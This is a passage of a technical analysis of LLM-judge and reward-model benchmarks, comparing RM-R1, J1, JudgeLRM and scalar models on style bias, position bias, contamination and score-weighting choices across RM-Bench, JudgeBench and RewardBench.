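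Easy = σ(*q* + *s*), Normal = σ(*q*), Hard = σ(*q* − *s*).

The value of *s* is half the difference between the log-odds of Easy and Hard accuracy. For INF-ORM, the log-odds are 2.42 and −0.21, so *s* is 1.31. The model is crude, but it predicts Normal accuracy to within three points for every judge in the table.

By this measure, RM-R1 responds to style less than INF-ORM does. If INF-ORM kept its preference for style but could tell right from wrong as well as the distilled 32B RM-R1, its gap would fall from 47 to about 36. The remaining drop, from 36 to 12.8, reflects a weaker preference for style. The raw scores also support this, since the distilled 32B model beats INF-ORM by 9 points on Normal but scores 2 points lower on Easy, where a preference for style helps. If its only advantage were being better at telling right from wrong, it should have scored higher on Easy as well.

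The comparison with other judges that write text is less favourable. The two Qwen versions of RM-R1, the distilled 32B version and Gemini 1.5 Pro all have an *s* between 0.47 and 0.49. The distilled 7B version is an exception, with an *s* of 0.19. The gap is 19.5 for the 7B Qwen version and 12.8 for the distilled 32B version, and the whole difference comes from better judgment of correctness.

These estimates pool four very different domains, so they could hide opposite biases like SteerLM-70B's. They suggest that most of the difference in style preference is between INF-ORM and judges that write text, whether or not those judges were trained to judge with reinforcement learning. RM-R1 differs from Gemini 1.5 Pro mainly in making fewer errors.

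### Math, code and chat

RM-R1's advantage is concentrated in math and code, where a judge can work out the answer, which is consistent with that explanation. The distilled 32B model leads INF-ORM by 26.2 points in math (91.8 against 65.6) and 17.3 in code (74.1 against 56.8), but by only 7.9 in chat (74.2 against 66.3) and 0.6 in safety (95.4 against 94.8). Math and code account for 84% of its lead.

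The two 32B versions of RM-R1 show the same pattern. The distilled version, which starts from a model that had already learned to reason at length, beats the Qwen version by 11.6 points in math and 7.3 in code but scores 1.1 points lower in chat. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports a similar split on another benchmark, RewardBench, for two 32B judges with the same base model and training data. The judge that reasoned before answering scored 98.3 on reasoning tasks, compared with 90.9 for the one that answered immediately, but it scored slightly lower on ordinary chat, at 94.7 against 96.1.

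RM-R1's chat score of 74.2 is close to the scores of several older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 71.6, the small scalar model Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B scored 71.3, and the scalar model Nemotron-340B scored 71.2. SOLAR-10.7B scored 78.6, higher than any version of RM-R1, although it scored close to chance in math and code.

Differences of a few points in chat scores mean little because Chen, Li and colleagues count only 129 chat prompts. The standard error of a 74.2% score would be 3.9 points if the nine comparisons for each prompt always came out the same way, and 1.3 points if they were independent. The actual standard error is somewhere between these values, so the 95% margin of error is between 2.5 and 7.6 points.

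The older models may not have been tested on the same chat prompts. Liu, Yao and colleagues give the number of chat prompts as 183 in their text and 129 in a table. One of their chat scores, 33.88%, equals 186 correct out of the 549 comparisons that 183 prompts produce, and no whole number of correct verdicts gives that score with 129 prompts. Chen, Li and colleagues repeat the 2024 scores for many older models, so they were probably comparing results on 129 prompts with results on 183.

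Chat is also where style bias was worst. For the 2024 models, Liu, Yao and colleagues break accuracy down by domain and difficulty together. Their top scorer, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had these results:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 60.8 |
| Math | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 59.2 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 45.2 |
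| Safety, should answer | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 | 6.8 |
| Safety, should refuse | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 1.8 |

In chat, this model distinguished correct responses from incorrect ones fairly well when their styles matched, but its accuracy fell sharply when they didn't. In math, it often failed to distinguish them. Teaching a judge to solve the problem should help a great deal with the weakness in math and much less with the sensitivity to style in chat.

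Chen, Li and colleagues report RM-R1's accuracy by domain and by difficulty, but not by both together, so its chat gap has to be estimated. An overall gap of 12.8 points means the gaps in the four domains add up to 51. If the distilled 32B model's style bias were equally strong in every domain, its gap would be about 20 points in chat and in code, 8 in math and 4 or 5 in safety. But the length difference is far larger in chat than elsewhere, so the chat gap may well exceed 20. At the extreme, all 51 points could come from chat, which would make RM-R1 nearly as biased there as the 2024 scalar model.

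RM-R1's training data includes OffsetBias pairs, but training on these pairs doesn't remove the bias by itself. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was also trained on them, and it scored 94.0 on Easy chat pairs and 39.3 on Hard ones, a gap of 54.7. The pairs may work better for training a judge that reasons.

### What the training adds

To find out how much of RM-R1's score comes from reasoning, Chen, Li and colleagues trained the 32B Qwen model in several ways and tested each on RM-Bench:

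| Training | Data | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Full set | 75.4 |
| Reasoning traces, then verdicts only | Full set | 76.7 |
| Reasoning traces, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | Full set | 79.1 |
| Verdicts only | About 9,000 pairs | 74.8 |
| Reasoning traces | About 9,000 pairs | 76.3 |

The full recipe beats verdict-only training by 3.7 points, and reinforcement learning adds 2.8 points over imitating the traces alone. Sampling error on an overall score is at most about 1.3 points, so these gains are probably real, though each method seems to have been trained only once.

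They are also small compared with the best RM-R1's 13-point lead over INF-ORM. Because they are overall scores, they don't show how much the style gap changed. Even if all 3.7 points came from the Hard split, reasoning would have cut the gap from about 27 points to 15.9, and the verdict-only model's gap would still have been much smaller than INF-ORM's.

Whitehouse and colleagues report larger gains for J1. The 70B model scored 82.7, against 69.5 for the Llama model it started from, and the 8B model scored 73.4, against 54.0 for its starting model. But much of the 70B model's gain did not require J1's training. DeepSeek's distilled Llama-70B, which started from the same Llama model and learned general reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, scored 80.8, a gain of 11.3 points compared with J1's 13.2. DeepSeek-R1 itself, a much larger model with no special training as a judge, scored 88.6.

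Comparing J1 with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge from the same group, gives a cleaner test of reinforcement learning because both learned from the same 22,000 pairs. EvalPlanner was trained with two rounds of direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed collection of better and worse judgments, whereas J1 generates new ones during training. EvalPlanner scored 82.1 at 70B, 0.6 points below J1, and 68.1 at 8B, 5.3 points below.

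The 0.6-point difference is too small to count as a gain, since RM-Bench scores ranged from 70.8 to 73.4 across the 8B versions with different rewards and prompts. Whitehouse and colleagues also judged each RM-Bench pair in a single random order, so any position bias adds to the noise. The 5.3-point gain at 8B is harder to dismiss as noise, but it may reflect better judgment of math as much as resistance to style, especially since J1 was trained on problems from MATH, the source of RM-Bench's math prompts.

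Experiments on newer base models give conflicting results on what reinforcement learning adds. In *ReflectRM*, Qwen3 models with no judge training scored 78.5 at 8B, almost as much as the 32B Qwen version of RM-R1, and 75.4 at 4B. Reinforcement learning on preference pairs alone raised the 4B model's score by 1.1 points and lowered the 8B model's by the same amount. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models, using GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts, and their models scored 85.0 at 4B and 83.4 at 8B.

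The two 4B models score 8.5 points apart, although they share a base model and were trained with much the same algorithm. They learned from different pairs, and *ReflectRM* limited each output to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut into the reasoning. The two groups may also have computed the score differently. Whatever the cause, a judge's RM-Bench score depends heavily on factors other than whether it was trained with reinforcement learning.

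The clearest evidence that reasoning itself helps comes from an 8B model by Wu and colleagues that can either answer immediately or reason first. It scored 80.3 on RM-Bench when it answered immediately and 88.2 when it reasoned. The 4B model scored 77.7 and 84.6. The reasoning mode had extra training, but that training left the score for immediate answers almost unchanged.

### Scores in other groups' papers

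The RM-R1 and J1 scores in later comparison tables add little because they are almost certainly copied from the developers' own figures. Wu and colleagues list the distilled 32B RM-R1 at 83.9, the 70B J1 at 82.7 and the 8B J1 at 73.4, and *ReflectRM* also gives 83.9 for RM-R1. All four figures match the developers' to the decimal, which would rarely happen if someone re-ran a judge that samples its text.

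Chen, Li and colleagues relied on the developers' figures for DeepSeek-GRM and had none for RM-Bench. Wu and colleagues list the 27B model at 72.7, so somebody other than its developers probably ran the test. That score is about the same as GPT-4o's 72.5 and far below those of the larger versions of RM-R1. It is an overall score, so it can't be used to judge DeepSeek-GRM's style gap.

Papers also report different scores for the same model. INF-ORM scores 70.9 in the RM-R1 paper and 73.8 in the table of Wu and colleagues. The scalar model ArmoRM scores 67.7 in the first and 69.3 in the second. The averaging method probably explains most of the difference. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains that the official scoring code gives the four domains equal weight, so a single chat prompt counts about four times as much as a math prompt. Averaging the domain scores with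 equal weight for every prompt gives 73.9 for INF-ORM and 69.3 for ArmoRM. The match with Wu and colleagues' table is less close for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, where the same calculation gives 70.5 and the table has 71.3.

The choice of weighting affects comparisons between reasoning and scalar models. In Wu and colleagues' table, RM-R1 and GPT-4o have their official scores, while several scalar models seem to have the higher prompt-weighted ones. Prompt weighting would raise the distilled 32B RM-R1 from 83.9 to 88.2, because it is strongest in the two largest domains, math and safety. This equals the best score Wu and colleagues report for their own 8B model. If they also used prompt weighting for that model, its apparent lead over RM-R1 disappears.

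### Scalar models without the gap

Newer scalar models have caught up with many of the first reasoning models. Wu and colleagues list Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model, at 82.6 and its 4B version at 81.6. The prompt-weighted score of the 32B Qwen version of RM-R1 would be 82.0, so an 8B model that writes no reasoning scores about the same as a 32B model that does. The improvement came from the training data, which Wang, Donoway and Murfet put at 26 million preference pairs, selected by the developers from 40 million. They credit the series with state-of-the-art resistance to length and formatting bias on RM-Bench.

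Wu and colleagues still found some of the earlier pattern when they compared open scalar and generative models by difficulty. The generative models did better on Hard pairs, and the scalar models did better on Easy pairs.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet show that a scalar model's style gap can shrink without any new data. They note that the longer answer wins in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and that reward models learn a strong preference for length from this mild imbalance. They trained a scalar model from Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork pairs, which also supplied most of RM-R1's training data. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 pairs would change the model's errors on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits, then retrained the model with weights chosen to trade Easy accuracy for Hard accuracy. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped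 the preferred and rejected answers.

Averaged over five training runs, the overall style gap fell from 45.2 to 17.0 points, while overall accuracy barely moved, from 66.9 to 66.4. That gap is smaller than the 7B Qwen version of RM-R1 has. The gaps by domain are more revealing:

| Domain | Style gap before reweighting | Style gap after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 |
| Math | 67.3 | 42.1 |
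| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 21.4 | −36.9 |
| Safety, should refuse | 2.2 | −7.0 |

The group chose the weights using RM-Bench, so these results aren't a fair test of how the model would perform on new material. On RewardBench 2, which the group also consulted when choosing its settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The drop was larger on harmless requests that sound harmful, where Easy accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2. A helpful answer to such a request is usually longer than a refusal, and the retrained model had learned to score the longer answer lower. A second version, with separate targets for each domain, had a wider overall gap of 29.4 points but a better overall accuracy of 68.6.

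In chat, style still affected the reweighted model's accuracy, even though the gap between Easy and Hard pairs was almost zero. The model scored 74.3 when the styles matched, but 65.5 on Easy pairs and 65.9 on Hard ones, so a difference in style lowered its accuracy by about nine points in both cases.

Reasoning has a clearer advantage in math. Reweighting left a gap of 42.1 points in that domain, because a model that can't check the solution must judge mostly by style. The distilled 32B RM-R1 averages 91.8% accuracy on math comparisons, so its math gap can't exceed 25 points.

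## Hard pairs: JudgeBench and the Chat Hard subset

JudgeBench has harder questions than RM-Bench and keeps style nearly constant instead of varying it on purpose, so it mostly measures whether a judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Chat Hard, a subset of the older benchmark RewardBench, is closer to a test of bias because it includes many wrong answers that look good on the surface.

### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

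Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on the idea that a model that gets a question right only some of the time will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers several times each and checked the results automatically. They dropped every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, then built each pair from one right and one wrong answer to the same question.

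JudgeBench has 350 pairs: 154 test knowledge with college-level exam questions from 14 subjects, 98 test reasoning with logic puzzles and similar problems, 56 come from math competitions and 42 from programming contests. The filter removes most questions because they don't produce both right and wrong answers. Only 347 of 1,400 exam questions did.

The automatic check sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its format. A judge could then have identified the "wrong" answer by its format, so Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini check each answer and discarded those on which the two checks disagreed.

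### What a failure on JudgeBench means

GPT-4o writes both answers in each pair, so they tend to share a style. The right answers average 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561. Lengths can still differ within a pair, but preferring the longer answer probably doesn't help a judge much overall.

A failure on JudgeBench is therefore usually a judgment error. Tan and colleagues also asked several models to solve the questions themselves, and most were about as accurate at solving as at judging. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 64.6% and 64.3%. The two rates differ more within categories. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, while GPT-4o was better at judging math (75.0%) than at solving it (58.9%).

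A high score on JudgeBench is weak evidence that a judge isn't swayed by style. A judge that strongly prefers long, formatted answers could still do well, because that preference favors the wrong answer in few of the benchmark's pairs.

The pairs are also unusually hard for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8% when it judged pairs built from its own answers. This doesn't affect comparisons among the 2025 reward models, since none of them was trained from GPT-4o.

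### Why guessing scores 25%

A judge sees every JudgeBench pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. It gets credit if it picks the right answer in both orders, or picks it in one order and calls a tie in the other. This is essentially position-consistent accuracy, on which guessing randomly between the two answers scores 25% and always picking the first answer scores 0%. With a simple prompt, a small Mistral model chose the first answer in 624 of 700 judgments and scored 7.4%.

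Tan and colleagues nevertheless use 50% as the guessing baseline, and describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simple prompt as no better than random. That baseline is right for scalar reward models, because order can't affect their verdicts. For a judge that reads both answers together, the baseline is 25%, so GPT-4o did about twice as well as random guessing.

The different baselines also distort comparisons between the two kinds of model. The 70B J1 is right about 71% of the time when each order counts separately, which is the fairer figure to compare with a scalar model's score. When the orders aren't counted separately, J1 scores 60.0%, which makes it look slightly worse than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model that scored 62.3%.

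### J1 on JudgeBench

Whitehouse and colleagues report these scores, all of them position-consistent accuracies:

| Judge | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama without judge training | 32.3 | 48.6 |
| Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 30.5 | 46.0 |
| EvalPlanner | 30.2 | 56.6 |
| J1 | 42.0 | 60.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 itself, which is far larger, scored 68.9, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 64.2.

With 350 pairs, a score near 50% or 60% has a standard error of about 2.6 points and a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. For a difference between two judges, the margin is about 7 points if their errors are unrelated, and somewhat less when, as here, they judge the same pairs. J1's gains over its starting models (9.7 points at 8B and 11.4 at 70B) and DeepSeek-R1's 8.9-point lead over the 70B J1 all exceed that margin.

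EvalPlanner is again the best comparison for isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because it was trained on the same pairs as J1. At 8B, J1 leads by 11.8 points, well outside the margin of error. At 70B, it leads by 3.4 points, or 12 of the 350 pairs, which is probably not statistically significant. That lead would be significant only if one judge was right and the other wrong on at most 37 pairs, which is unlikely when each judge gets at least 140 wrong. On RM-Bench, J1 also had a clear lead at 8B and almost none at 70B.

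J1's gain over its starting model at 8B depends heavily on the prompt. Whitehouse and colleagues got 32.3 from Llama 8B without J1's training, but Tan and colleagues got 40.9 from the same model on the same pairs, only 1.1 points below J1's 42.0. Tan and colleagues told the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two, and they allowed ties, which makes the scoring a little more lenient. This suggests that a good prompt can produce much of the same improvement at 8B, but J1 might also gain from that prompt, so its training may still help.

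The distilled models' results raise a similar doubt. On RM-Bench, the distilled 70B Llama came within two points of J1, but on JudgeBench it scored below ordinary Llama. Whitehouse and colleagues capped the judges' output at 4,096 tokens. J1 typically reasons for about 500, but models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were trained on much longer reasoning. If the cap applied to them too, they may sometimes have reached it before giving a verdict, which could explain part of J1's 14-point lead over the distilled 70B model on JudgeBench.

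The pairwise 8B versions of J1 trained on both orders of each response pair scored between 39.4 and 45.4, depending on the prompt, reward, output format and training settings. The lowest score is 7 points above the 32.3 that Whitehouse and colleagues measured for the untrained model.

### Other groups' results on JudgeBench

RM-R1's developers did not test it on JudgeBench, but *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) lists scores of 78.8 for the distilled 32B version and 78.1 for the 14B one. These scores probably come from one of the few evaluations of RM-R1 not run by its developers.

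RM-R1's JudgeBench scores are hard to compare with J1's because *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* averages the four categories equally, so each coding pair counts almost four times as much as a knowledge pair. Weighting every pair equally gives about 79 for the 32B version and 74 for the 14B version. The paper's table lists DeepSeek-R1 at 78.8, with category scores identical to those of Tan and colleagues, whose overall figure is 73.1. With every pair weighted equally, the 32B RM-R1 therefore leads DeepSeek-R1 by about five points, which is within sampling error.

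Most of that lead comes from knowledge questions, where RM-R1 scored 76.0 and DeepSeek-R1 59.1. This is surprising, because a 32B model should contain less knowledge than one twenty times its size. One possible explanation is that RM-R1 judged each pair in only one order, which would raise its score. If so, the comparable figure is J1's 71%, and RM-R1 is still ahead.

General reasoning models do well on JudgeBench without being trained as judges. In tests by Tan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6 at low reasoning effort and 80.9 at high effort. The model and prompt stayed the same, so the higher score is good evidence that reasoning itself helps.

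The benefit of reasoning is again largest where a judge can work out the answer. On coding pairs, four of the five scalar models that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.9%. On knowledge pairs, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.1% and the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 59.7%, although the two-order scoring makes the test harder for DeepSeek-R1. The category scores are imprecise, particularly for coding, which has only 42 pairs. When Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge set from 154 pairs to 770, the six models they tested kept the same ranking, but some scores moved by four points.

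### Chat Hard

*RewardBench* (2024) is a collection of prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Its Chat Hard subset has 456 of these pairs. Many come from LLMBar, an earlier test of whether judges notice when an answer doesn't follow the instruction. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes the LLMBar examples in RewardBench as adversarial. Typically, the rejected answer is fluent and well organised but responds to a slightly different request.

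Judges usually see each RewardBench pair in only one order, so guessing scores 50%. The scores below come from tables by Chen, Li and colleagues and from tables by Whitehouse and colleagues.

| Judge | Type | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 92.7 | 46.1 |
| JudgeLRM | Reasoning | 92.9 | 56.4 |
| RM-R1 7B, Qwen | Reasoning | 94.1 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted | 96.9 | 77.4 |
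| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Reasoning | 94.1 | 78.3 |
| J1 8B | Reasoning | 92.9 | 80.3 |
| RM-R1 32B, distilled | Reasoning | 95.3 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted | 92.3 | 80.6 |
| RM-R1 32B, Qwen | Reasoning | 95.3 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 95.3 | 83.6 |
| J1 70B | Reasoning | 96.1 | 90.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 96.6 | 91.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 95.8 | 91.4 |

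Every judge in the table does well on ordinary chat, but scores on Chat Hard, where the wrong answer is attractive, range from chance for the untrained 8B Llama to 91%. The drop from Chat to Chat Hard is a rougher measure than RM-Bench's style gap because the two subsets use different prompts, and those in Chat Hard may be harder to judge even without an attractive wrong answer.

A high score on Chat Hard also doesn't show that a judge resists length and formatting bias. INF-ORM scores 91.0 on Chat Hard but only 44.8 on RM-Bench's Hard split. A judge can learn to detect when an answer ignores the request and still prefer long answers.

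J1 improves on its starting models by 34.2 points at 8B and 12.7 at 70B. Most of this gain probably comes from the training pairs. In the chat portion of J1's training data, the rejected answer responds to an altered version of the user's request, and some of LLMBar's wrong answers were made in much the same way. EvalPlanner was trained on the same data without J1's form of reinforcement learning, and it scored higher than J1 at 8B (84.0) and about the same at 70B (89.5).

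DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning stage raised its Chat Hard score from 77.2 to 78.3, a gain far smaller than the margin of error. Combining 32 judgments with the meta reward model raised it to 85.7. These are the developers' own figures, which the other two groups copied.

### RM-R1's training, step by step

Chen, Li and colleagues trained the 32B Qwen model in stages to see what each part of their recipe contributes on RewardBench:

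| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.5 |
| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.1 |
| With rubrics and sorting into chat and reasoning | 92.3 | 82.6 | 90.8 |
| Full recipe, with imitation of reasoning traces first | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.4 |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but on Chat Hard it accounts for 7.2 of the 8.8 points gained. The remaining 1.6 points are within sampling error, since a score of 82% on 456 pairs has a standard error of 1.8 points.

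Reinforcement learning alone also lowered the score on ordinary chat by 3.3 points. A weaker preference for attractive answers could explain both this drop and the gain on Chat Hard, because that preference helps on ordinary chat, where the better answer usually looks better too, and hurts on Chat Hard. The drop amounts to only about 12 pairs, so it could also be due to chance.

It is less clear that the written reasoning caused the gains. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a version on the full set of pairs to give only verdicts, and it scored 90.9 overall on RewardBench, half a point below the full recipe and 1.4 points above reinforcement learning alone. They give no Chat Hard score for this version, but most of the overall improvement evidently comes from learning the preferences in the training pairs, with or without reasoning.

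### Contamination and model selection

A benchmark score is misleading if the judge was trained on the test pairs or close copies of them, because it may have memorized which answer is better instead of comparing the two. On Chat Hard, such a judge would seem able to resist attractive wrong answers in general when it had only learned to reject these particular ones.

Chen, Li and colleagues mark three Skywork models for possible contamination on RewardBench, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which has the highest Chat Hard score in the table. They don't mark INF-ORM, which scores almost the same, so contamination alone can't explain why scalar models outscore RM-R1.

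RM-R1 may have a milder form of the same problem. About 75% of its training examples come from Skywork's preference collection. Chen, Li and colleagues removed one source from that collection because of the telltale formatting marker, not to address overlap with a benchmark.

Training data probably overlaps with other parts of RewardBench too. The best reward models reach 97% on its math and code pairs. Tan and colleagues think contamination is the likely cause, because many developers train on PRM800K, the source of some of the math pairs.

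Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of J1 to report by its overall accuracy on RewardBench. This inflates J1's scores on that benchmark, because the version that scores highest is usually helped by luck. If they had chosen among ten equally good versions, luck would add about 0.8 points to the 70B model's overall score and about 1.4 to its Chat Hard score, or less if the versions made similar mistakes. That is small compared with the 12.7-point gain on Chat Hard, but larger than many of the differences between leading models. J1's JudgeBench scores are less affected, because Whitehouse and colleagues didn't use JudgeBench directly to choose the version.

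Wu and colleagues add that RewardBench is close to saturation and favours reward models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4. Its scores may also be poor predictors of how useful a reward model is. In the experiments in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

### JudgeLRM and DeepSeek-R1

Chen, Hu and colleagues claim in their abstract that the 7B JudgeLRM beats DeepSeek-R1 by 2.79% in F1 score. The result comes from PandaLM, a test of about 1,000 pairs of answers in which people marked the first as better, the second as better, or the two as tied. Their table shows a slightly smaller F1 lead, 75.1 to 72.5. DeepSeek-R1 agrees with the human labels slightly more often, at 78.7% to JudgeLRM's 78.3%.

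The two measures differ because this F1 score gives the three outcomes equal weight. Ties make up about 10% of the test but a third of the score, so handling ties well raises the score a lot. When Chen, Hu and colleagues removed the ties, the F1 scores were 83.5 for JudgeLRM and 83.4 for DeepSeek-R1. The two models are about equally good at picking the better answer, which is still a respectable result for JudgeLRM, a 7B model.

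The test is easy by current standards. In one example, two small, old models write study notes on the history of the United States. One states twice that the country has had a "tumultuous and tumultuous history", and the other gives a numbered list of dates. Choosing between them takes little reasoning, since a general preference for structure would be enough.

Chen, Hu and colleagues also report that JudgeLRM's advantage over ordinary supervised training grows with the share of questions that require reasoning. This finding is based on only five categories and on a language model's ratings of how much reasoning each pair needs. In one of their examples, the explanation for the rating describes *x* = 2 as a correct solution of *x*³ − 4*x*² + 6*x* − 24 = 0, when the solution is *x* = 4.

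JudgeLRM does much worse when others test it on harder pairs. Chen, Li and colleagues, who are competitors, measured its score on Chat Hard at 56.4%, 27 points below the score Whitehouse and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1. An unsuitable prompt probably doesn't explain the low score, because JudgeLRM scored a normal 92.9% on ordinary chat in the same test. The 7B Qwen version of RM-R1, which starts from the same model as the 7B JudgeLRM, scored 74.6% on Chat Hard. On RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness, JudgeLRM scored 53.1 and that version of RM-R1 scored 66.4.

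Training on GPT-4's scores is one likely cause of JudgeLRM's low score. The training data was not designed to pair a plain answer that follows the request with a polished one that doesn't, though some such pairs may have occurred by chance. Wu and colleagues see a preference for GPT-4-trained models in RewardBench, which should have helped JudgeLRM, so its low score is stronger evidence of a weakness.

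### Newer tests and newer judges

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original's recycled prompts with new ones written by people, which makes overlap with training data less likely. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench, partly because of its format. The benchmark has 1,865 cases, and in all but one subset, which covers ties, the judge must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). A judge that prefers the right answer to each wrong one 90% of the time would prefer it to all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

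The RM-R1, J1 and JudgeLRM papers report no scores on RewardBench 2. *Beyond Rubrics* avoids the selection problem in J1's RewardBench results by setting aside 500 cases for developing its method and testing on the remaining 1,263.

*Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Libra Bench, a harder test of math. It contains 3,740 answers, half of them correct, from five reasoning models to 204 difficult competition problems. The judge is given one answer at a time, without the reasoning behind it, and must label it correct or incorrect. Answer order therefore can't affect the judgment, and guessing scores 50%.

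| Judges | Accuracy on Libra Bench |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 55.1–66.6 |
| Prompted models without long reasoning | 50.9–69.1 |
| Prompted reasoning models | 73.7–78.8 |
| Libra-RM, trained to judge with reinforcement learning | 80.0–81.7 |

Judges that reason did clearly better than those that don't, even though Zhou, Li and colleagues chose the cut-off score that maximised each scalar model's accuracy. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the best model on Chat Hard, scored 55.1, only slightly better than guessing.

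None of the four 2025 families appears in these results. The closest model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which scored 73.7 and was the starting model for the best version of RM-R1. It accepted 43% of the wrong answers and rejected only 10% of the right ones, so its main fault was leniency. The math version of Libra-RM, which began from the same pretrained model, accepted 25% of the wrong answers. Imitation alone brought that version to about 77% accuracy, and reinforcement learning raised it to 81.7%. Reinforcement learning added more here than it did for RM-R1 on RM-Bench, but this result comes from the developers' own benchmark and from math, where verdicts are easiest to check.

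Zhou, Li and colleagues report a JudgeBench score of 77.1 for the general version of Libra-RM, close to the figures for RM-R1. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict improved JudgeBench scores by more than 7% for both of its models. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, has a higher average across RM-Bench and JudgeBench than the best RM-R1 model.

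RewardBench is now a poor measure of what judge training adds. In *ReflectRM*, a 4B Qwen3 model with no judge training scored 84.8 overall, almost the same as the 7B Qwen version of RM-R1 at 85.2. Reinforcement learning on preference pairs lowered the 4B model's score by 0.8 points and raised the 8B model's by 1.4.

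## Position: does the verdict survive swapping the answers?

A judge can fail a JudgeBench pair by preferring the wrong answer in both orders or by changing its verdict when the answers are swapped. Only a changed verdict suggests position bias. The JudgeLRM and J1 papers include figures that separate these failures. Both families change their verdicts less often than the models they started from, but the largest J1 still does so on a fifth of JudgeBench's pairs.

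### What a single order hides

When a judge sees a pair in both orders, it can be right both times, wrong both times or right only once. Call the shares of pairs *R*, *W* and *F*, which add up to 100%. *R* is position-consistent accuracy and *F* is the rate of verdict flips. A flipped pair is right in exactly one order, so the judge's average accuracy over the two orders is

accuracy = *R* + *F*/2.

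On a benchmark that shows each pair only once, a judge that is right on 70% of pairs and never flips therefore gets the same 70% score as one that is consistently right on only 50% and flips on 40%.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes testing both answer orders as standard practice, but many published scores, including J1's on RewardBench and RM-Bench, come from a single order. One reason is that testing a second order doubles the number of judgments. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tries to avoid the extra judgments by predicting from a judge's internal activations whether swapping the answers would change its verdict.

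A judge can flip its verdict because it prefers one position or because it is guessing. A judge that always picks the first answer flips on every pair, and one that guesses at random flips on half of them. The direction of the flips helps to tell these cases apart. In a flip towards the first answer, the judge picked whichever answer came first. Guessing produces about as many of these as flips towards the second answer, so position bias in the strict sense is the imbalance between the two kinds of flip.

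### JudgeLRM flips less but leans the other way

Chen, Hu and colleagues report position bias in both directions for the 7B JudgeLRM. They tested it on held-out pairs from JudgeLM, the collection of GPT-4 judgments that also supplied its training data. The table includes the Qwen model that JudgeLRM started from and an older judge, also called JudgeLM, that was trained to imitate GPT-4.

| Judge | Same preference in both orders | Flips towards first answer | Flips towards second answer | Imbalance |
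|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 | 13.11, towards first |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained as a judge | 77.11 | 12.96 | 9.93 | 3.04, towards first |
| JudgeLRM 7B | 84.50 | 5.39 | 10.11 | 4.72, towards second |

Training cut the total flip rate from 22.9% to 15.5%. The entire drop came from flips towards the first answer, while flips towards the second stayed at about 10% of pairs. The imbalance between the two directions grew from 3.04 to 4.72 points and reversed. Before training, 57% of the flips went to the first answer, and afterwards 65% went to the second. The test set has about 5,000 pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain the change.

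JudgeLRM depends less on order overall and has acquired a mild preference for the second answer. Chen, Hu and colleagues describe this as more balanced evaluation, but on their own measure JudgeLRM is more balanced than JudgeLM and less balanced than the Qwen model it started from.

The paper doesn't explain this preference. JudgeLRM's reward has no term for order, so training could have produced the preference just as it can produce one for length. If GPT-4 scored the second answer higher somewhat more often on pairs that were hard for the judge, picking the second answer would have earned more reward.

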